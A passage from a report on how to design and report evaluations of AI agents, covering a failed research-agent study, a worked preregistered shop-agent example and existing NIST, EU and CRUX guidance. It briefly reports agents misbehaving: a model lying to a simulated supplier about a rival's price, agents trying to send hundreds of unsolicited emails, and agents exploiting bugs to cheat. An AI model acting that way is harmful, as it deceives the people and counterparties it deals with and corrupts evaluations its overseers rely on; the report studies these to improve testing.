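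The scaffold could still have caused the poor results. The OpenClaw bug forced the agent working on the alarm to restart 14 times and the other agent five times, and each restart lost some of what the agent had been working on. The researchers therefore gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, the opposite mistake from leaving money unspent. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes over time, but its experiments were again too small and it had no new idea. This makes OpenClaw a less likely explanation, though the test was only one more run on one of the two questions.

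The graders were not neutral either. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers. Stephan Rabanser, one of the study's five leaders, is also an author of the original alarm paper. The team discloses that some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, a view that these results support. Outsiders could check the personality study in detail, but the researchers withheld the alarm agent's paper and full logs when they published their findings, because the original alarm paper was still unpublished.

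The causes of failure are harder to establish than the failure itself. The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs, according to its essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Team members still disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged their work poorly or became too attached to their first ideas. The instructions may also have contributed, since the agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing.

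Kirgis and colleagues contrast these failures with the app study, in which an older Claude model succeeded with a similar setup. They suggest that some open-ended research is harder for agents than engineering. That is plausible, but the graders had very different standards. Apple's reviewers approved an app with a broken switch, while Kirgis and colleagues wanted research good enough for a top conference. An expert app designer might have rejected the app too.

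Two papers are not enough to support the essay's title. Its subtitle, "Early evidence from two case studies", is more accurate. The researchers plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. If the original authors accepted one of those papers, that would show an agent can do this kind of research, but not whether the newer model was better or whether Opus 4.8 could have succeeded on another question.

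## Designing and reporting a sound evaluation

Suppose a company wants to claim that its agent runs a small shop better than a simple stocking program. To support the claim, it has to make most of its design decisions before it sees any results. In the hypothetical study below, the agent and the program each run the same 32 simulated shops for a year. Andon Labs reported $810 in fees for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra, so the agent's 32 runs would cost about $26,000 at that rate.

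### The claim, the shops and the outcome

"Better" and "a small shop" are both too vague to test. The company first has to say which shops it means, for example kiosks in office buildings that sell 20 to 60 products and start with $5,000. It also has to say how they differ, for example in rent, passing trade and supplier reliability. A simulator then draws shops at random from this population. If the company's engineers chose the shops themselves, they might unknowingly pick ones that suit the agent.

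The main outcome is the shop's cash after one simulated year, once it has paid for rent, stock and any model fees. Unsold stock counts for nothing, so both the agent and the program know the closing date. The company can also record waste, empty shelves and complaints, but it has to name in advance the one outcome that decides the claim. If it tested ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, it would have a 40% chance of finding at least one difference between two equally good managers.

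The company also decides how large an advantage would matter. If the owner spends 50 hours a year supervising the agent and values that time at $30 an hour, the agent has to earn $1,500 a year more than the program to be worth using.

Each week, the program reorders whatever sold over the past four weeks and adds a fixed markup. This is a weaker baseline than AutoVend's rule-based program, which beat four of five agents, so the claim must still describe the program as simple. The program gets the same starting money, suppliers and sales records as the agent, and engineers should put similar effort into improving it. If they spend a month on the agent's instructions and an afternoon on the program, the result will partly reflect that difference in effort.

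### Fixing the agent and its permitted help

The company records the exact version of the model, the provider that runs it, the scaffold's code, the instructions, the reasoning effort and each run's spending limit. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It recommends comparing a few early results with published scores to catch a faulty version.

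In the shop study, nobody may help the agent during a run, except to restart the simulator if the computer running it fails. CRUX, the project behind the App Store study, instead follows Kapoor and colleagues' recommendation to let people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, as long as they record when, why and how they did it. That suits a study of what an agent can do at its best. The shop study compares the agent with a rival that needs no help, so any help the agent needs is a disadvantage of using it.

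### Pilot runs

Pilot runs reveal bugs, let the engineers improve the agent's instructions and show how much results vary. They have to use different shops from the final runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the data used for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests splitting a benchmark into two to five items for early experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test. A simulator can easily produce new shops, so the company doesn't have to divide up a fixed set.

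Suppose the engineers try the agent on three shops while they repair bugs, then test three sets of instructions on ten more. Even if all three sets are equally good, the one with the highest average balance will look about $570 better than it is, through luck. This assumes that balances have a standard deviation of $3,000 and that half of the variance comes from differences between shops.

A pilot gives only a rough idea of how many final runs the study needs. If the differences between agent and program have a standard deviation of $3,000 across ten pilot shops, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about $2,100 to $5,500, so the study could need from 15 to 105 pairs of runs. The company can therefore plan to recalculate the number halfway through, using only how much the differences vary and not which side is ahead.

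### The number of runs and the shared demand

Suppose the yearly balance has a standard deviation of $3,000 for both the agent and the program. If they run different shops, detecting a $1,500 difference with 80% power takes about 63 runs of each, by the usual sample-size formula.

A comparison with five runs on each side, the number behind most Vending-Bench averages, would reliably detect only differences above about $5,300. Estimating the standard deviation from the same runs raises that figure to about $6,100. If the agent's true advantage were $1,500, the comparison would detect it only about 12% of the time.

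The company can save money by pairing the runs, so that the agent and the program get the same shops and the same customers. If two balances each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, their difference has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the paired difference is σ², half of what it would be with separate shops, so about 32 pairs are enough. With a correlation of 0.2, the study would need 51.

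A paired comparison requires the simulator to generate each day's visitors, weather and supplier failures in advance. If it draws random numbers as events happen, the two runs can draw different numbers once their orders differ, and they will then no longer face the same demand. Each pair also needs its own shop and demand pattern, whereas AutoVend used one demand pattern for all the agents' runs.

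Because the program costs almost nothing to run, the company can also run it on thousands of shops and learn its true average almost exactly. It can then tell whether the agent's shops were easier than usual. With a correlation of 0.5, if the program earned $400 above its true average in those shops, the company subtracts $200 from the agent's average before comparing the two averages. This adjustment removes a quarter of the variance in the agent's results.

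| Design | Agent runs | Model fees |
|---|---|---|
| Different shops for agent and program | 63 | $51,000 |
| Same shops | 32 | $26,000 |
| Same shops, adjusted using thousands of program runs | 24 | $19,000 |

The company chooses the second design because it is easier to explain. Its stopping rule is to finish all 32 pairs, whatever the early results look like.

### Registering the plan

Before the final runs, the company publishes its plan with a date it can't alter later. The plan contains the claim, the population of shops, the main outcome, the agent's settings, the number of pairs and the calculation that will decide whether the claim holds. It also covers what the company will do if a run crashes or the agent cheats. Medical researchers routinely register trials this way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice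 for AI evaluations too, though in its glossary rather than in its steps for evaluators.

The company may still change its plan or explore the results in other ways, but readers can see which analyses it planned in advance and which it added later.

Even with registration, a company could run the whole study in private and register a plan only after finding one that works. To prevent this, an outsider can draw the random seeds for the 32 shops after the company has registered its plan and frozen the agent. Any earlier private runs then count only as pilots, because they took place in other shops.

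A company that wants to keep its plan secret until it publishes can instead post the plan's cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the plan. When the company releases the plan, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

### Counting every run

Every run gets a number when it starts, before anyone knows how it will end, and a label marking it as a pilot or a final run. In this example, the company would report 66 agent runs: 3 while repairing bugs, 30 while comparing instructions and 33 in the final study. One final run had to start again because the simulator's computer failed. The fees for all 66 come to about $53,000, twice the cost of the 32 runs in the headline result.

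The rule for counting failed runs can change the conclusion. Suppose the agent finishes ahead of the program in 28 shops, by an average of $2,500. In the other four, it runs out of money and finishes an average of $6,000 behind. Its average advantage over all 32 shops is about $1,440. If the company left out the four failures as "technical problems", it would report an average advantage of $2,500.

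Under the registered plan, a run therefore counts unless the simulator itself fails, in which case the agent starts the same shop again. A run still counts if the scaffold crashes, because a customer would be affected by that crash too.

### Checking the scoring

Before the final runs, the company tests the scoring on a manager that does nothing, as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist would suggest. It also tests the scoring on a short scripted run whose correct balance someone has worked out by hand. Afterwards, people outside the company recalculate the accounts of a few randomly chosen runs and read the logs of the most surprising runs.

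If AI models search the remaining logs for cheating, the reviewers can add a few logs that are known to contain it. If the search finds only six of ten known cases, it has probably also missed cheating in the other logs.

The plan has to define cheating for this task. Exploiting a bug to create money clearly counts. Lying to a supplier about a rival's price, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vending-Bench 2, is harder to classify, because some human shopkeepers do it and the simulated supplier never checks. The company could ban such lies in the agent's instructions, or publish the result with and without the runs where they occurred.

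### Reporting the result

The average advantage of $1,440 has a 95% confidence interval of about $360 to $2,520, given a standard deviation of $3,000 across the 32 differences. The agent did better than the simple program, but the study doesn't show that the advantage is worth the owner's $1,500 of supervision.

An accurate summary would read, "In 32 simulated office kiosks, our agent ended the year an average of $1,440 ahead of a simple stocking program (95% interval $360 to $2,520). It ran out of money in four of them." An owner with one kiosk may care more about the four failures than the average gain. The company also publishes the result for each kiosk, all 66 runs, the total fees, every human intervention and as many logs as it can.

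The result still depends on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones.

### When the full study is too expensive

Whether shorter runs save money depends on how luck in one week affects later weeks. A three-month run costs about a quarter as much as a year-long one. If luck in one week is unrelated to luck in the next, the agent's advantage also shrinks to a quarter, but the standard deviation only halves, so the study needs four times as many pairs and costs the same. If most of the luck comes from one early event that affects everything later, such as the choice of supplier, both shrink to a quarter, and 32 short pairs are enough. Either way, the company can claim only that its agent is better over three months. Growth slowed later in most of AutoVend's runs, so the claim might not hold for a year.

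Scores that record partial progress contain more information than a pass or fail. If the company recorded only which side won each shop, it would need about 50 pairs instead of 32. A measure that depends less on luck than profit does, such as the share of days with empty shelves, might need fewer than 32. But the measure has to predict what the owner cares about. In AutoVend, the agent that wasted the least stock came fourth out of five in profit.

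A sequential design lets the company stop early under rules it sets in advance. Suppose it tests the difference after 16 pairs and again after 32. Using the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors both times would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 8%. Thresholds of 2.80 for the first test and 1.98 for the second keep it at 5%. If the agent's true advantage is $3,000, the study will stop after 16 pairs about 88% of the time. The company could also stop if the agent is behind at that point. That would end half of the studies in which the two are equally good, but only about 2% of those in which the agent is truly $1,500 better.

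The company's last option is to make a narrower claim. With five runs each on separate shops, it could publish the average difference with an interval of plus or minus about $4,400. It could also report only that its agent finished a year in profit, which takes one run.

### The least evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent can do this task | One success that someone independent has checked, with a full log and a list of human interventions |
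| An agent can do it without help | The same, with a record showing that nobody intervened during the run |
| No agent can do this task | No number of failures is enough. Failures with several scaffolds and large budgets support only "these agents did not do it" |
| This agent succeeds more than half the time | Five planned runs, all successful |
| This agent succeeds more than 95% of the time | 59 planned runs, all successful |
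| This agent beats the baseline in this shop | Repeated runs of both in that shop, with enough power to detect a difference that matters |
| This agent beats the baseline in shops of this kind | Paired runs in a random sample of such shops, 32 in the example |
| A certain change improved the agent | Repeated runs of two versions that differ only in that change |
| This agent would do better in real shops | A trial in several real shops, with similar shops under the usual management over the same months |

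The numbers for the success rates are calculated to a one-sided 95% standard, assuming independent runs. Every row also depends on sound scoring. Most of the famous demonstrations, including the C compiler and the App Store app, support the claim in the first row well, but it is a mistake to cite them as evidence for the claims in the other rows.

### Existing guidance

The main American guidance on testing language models, NIST's AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The office responsible has since changed its name, and its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, showed no final version in late November.

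*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft on automated benchmarks for models and agents. The draft recommends that evaluators state what they want to measure, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. It also warns that a model with internet access can look up answers.

In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), some of the researchers behind the study of agents' reliability object that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to rule out presenting a single run as proof that an agent is reliable.

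The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal force. Companies can choose whether to follow it, but those that don't must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests were about independent external evaluations.

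The code's Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that the test measures what it should and the result holds outside the test. Companies must also draw out a model's full abilities with the best available methods, for example by giving it suitable tools and enough computing time, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). They must also let qualified outsiders assess the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: when the company has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one, and when it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

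These rules would not apply to a company promoting its shop agent. The chapter that contains them, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only models that pose "systemic risk", not the systems that people build with them. The AI Office is also still working out the details. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on a workshop about who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator, and its *Call for participants* invites experts to another workshop about the evaluations themselves.

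CRUX's advice comes from researchers and is not binding, but it fits projects such as Andon Market best. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what ability they are testing, document interventions, analyse and release logs, watch the agent in real time, do dry runs and report costs. They found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, and a cost reported alongside the result.

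Watching agents as they run matters more when they act in the real world than in a simulation. In the AI Village project, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using a second agent to flag such behaviour as it happens.

According to all of this guidance, a test needs a clear purpose and its conditions affect the result. The EU code and CRUX focus mainly on what a model can do at its best, while the researchers at Princeton focus mainly on how consistently it performs.

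None of it requires a company to register its plan publicly, publish the number of attempts it made or complete a minimum number of runs. Reporting a full count of attempts, the rule that would have helped most with the cases in this report, is therefore still voluntary.

### Cost, secrecy and leaked tasks

Evaluators can reasonably object to the cost of 32 paired runs, although real-world demonstrations can also be expensive, as Andon Market's losses show. Counting the runs that took place costs almost nothing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators with little money can't do everything, and says that what they should do first is an open question. A run count and a record of interventions would be a good start.

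Companies also have good reasons to keep run logs secret, because the logs show how the scaffold works and can contain customers' details. But the number of attempts reveals very little. Google could have reported how many times its agents had tried to build an operating system and still kept the prompt secret. A company can also let an outside evaluator read the logs under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the evaluator's conclusions.

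The risk of leaking tasks is harder to avoid. A published log can contain both the task and a solution, and developers may later train models on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers never see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme starts by testing models that handle both images and text on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

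Keeping tasks and logs secret prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. Logs also contain information that scores leave out. Researchers at Princeton University read logs from τ-bench's customer service tasks, for example, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

Simulated shops partly avoid this problem, because the company can publish the logs of all 32 shops and draw new shops for its next study. Future agents may still learn the simulator's general rules from those logs, as Claude Fable 5.2 had learned Vending-Bench's rules from the original paper. When a task is harder to replace, evaluators can release its logs after retiring it.

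### Questions for a reader of any demonstration

1. Is the claim that an agent can do this, that it usually does, or that it does it better than something else?
2. How many attempts did the developers make, including pilots and failures?
3. Did they choose the measure of success and the stopping point before they saw the results?
4. What did people do before the run, during it and between attempts?
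5. What would a person or a simple program have achieved with the same money and time?
6. Who checked the result, and could the agent have copied the answer or cheated?
7. Which costs does the published figure leave out?
8. Can anyone outside the company read the logs?
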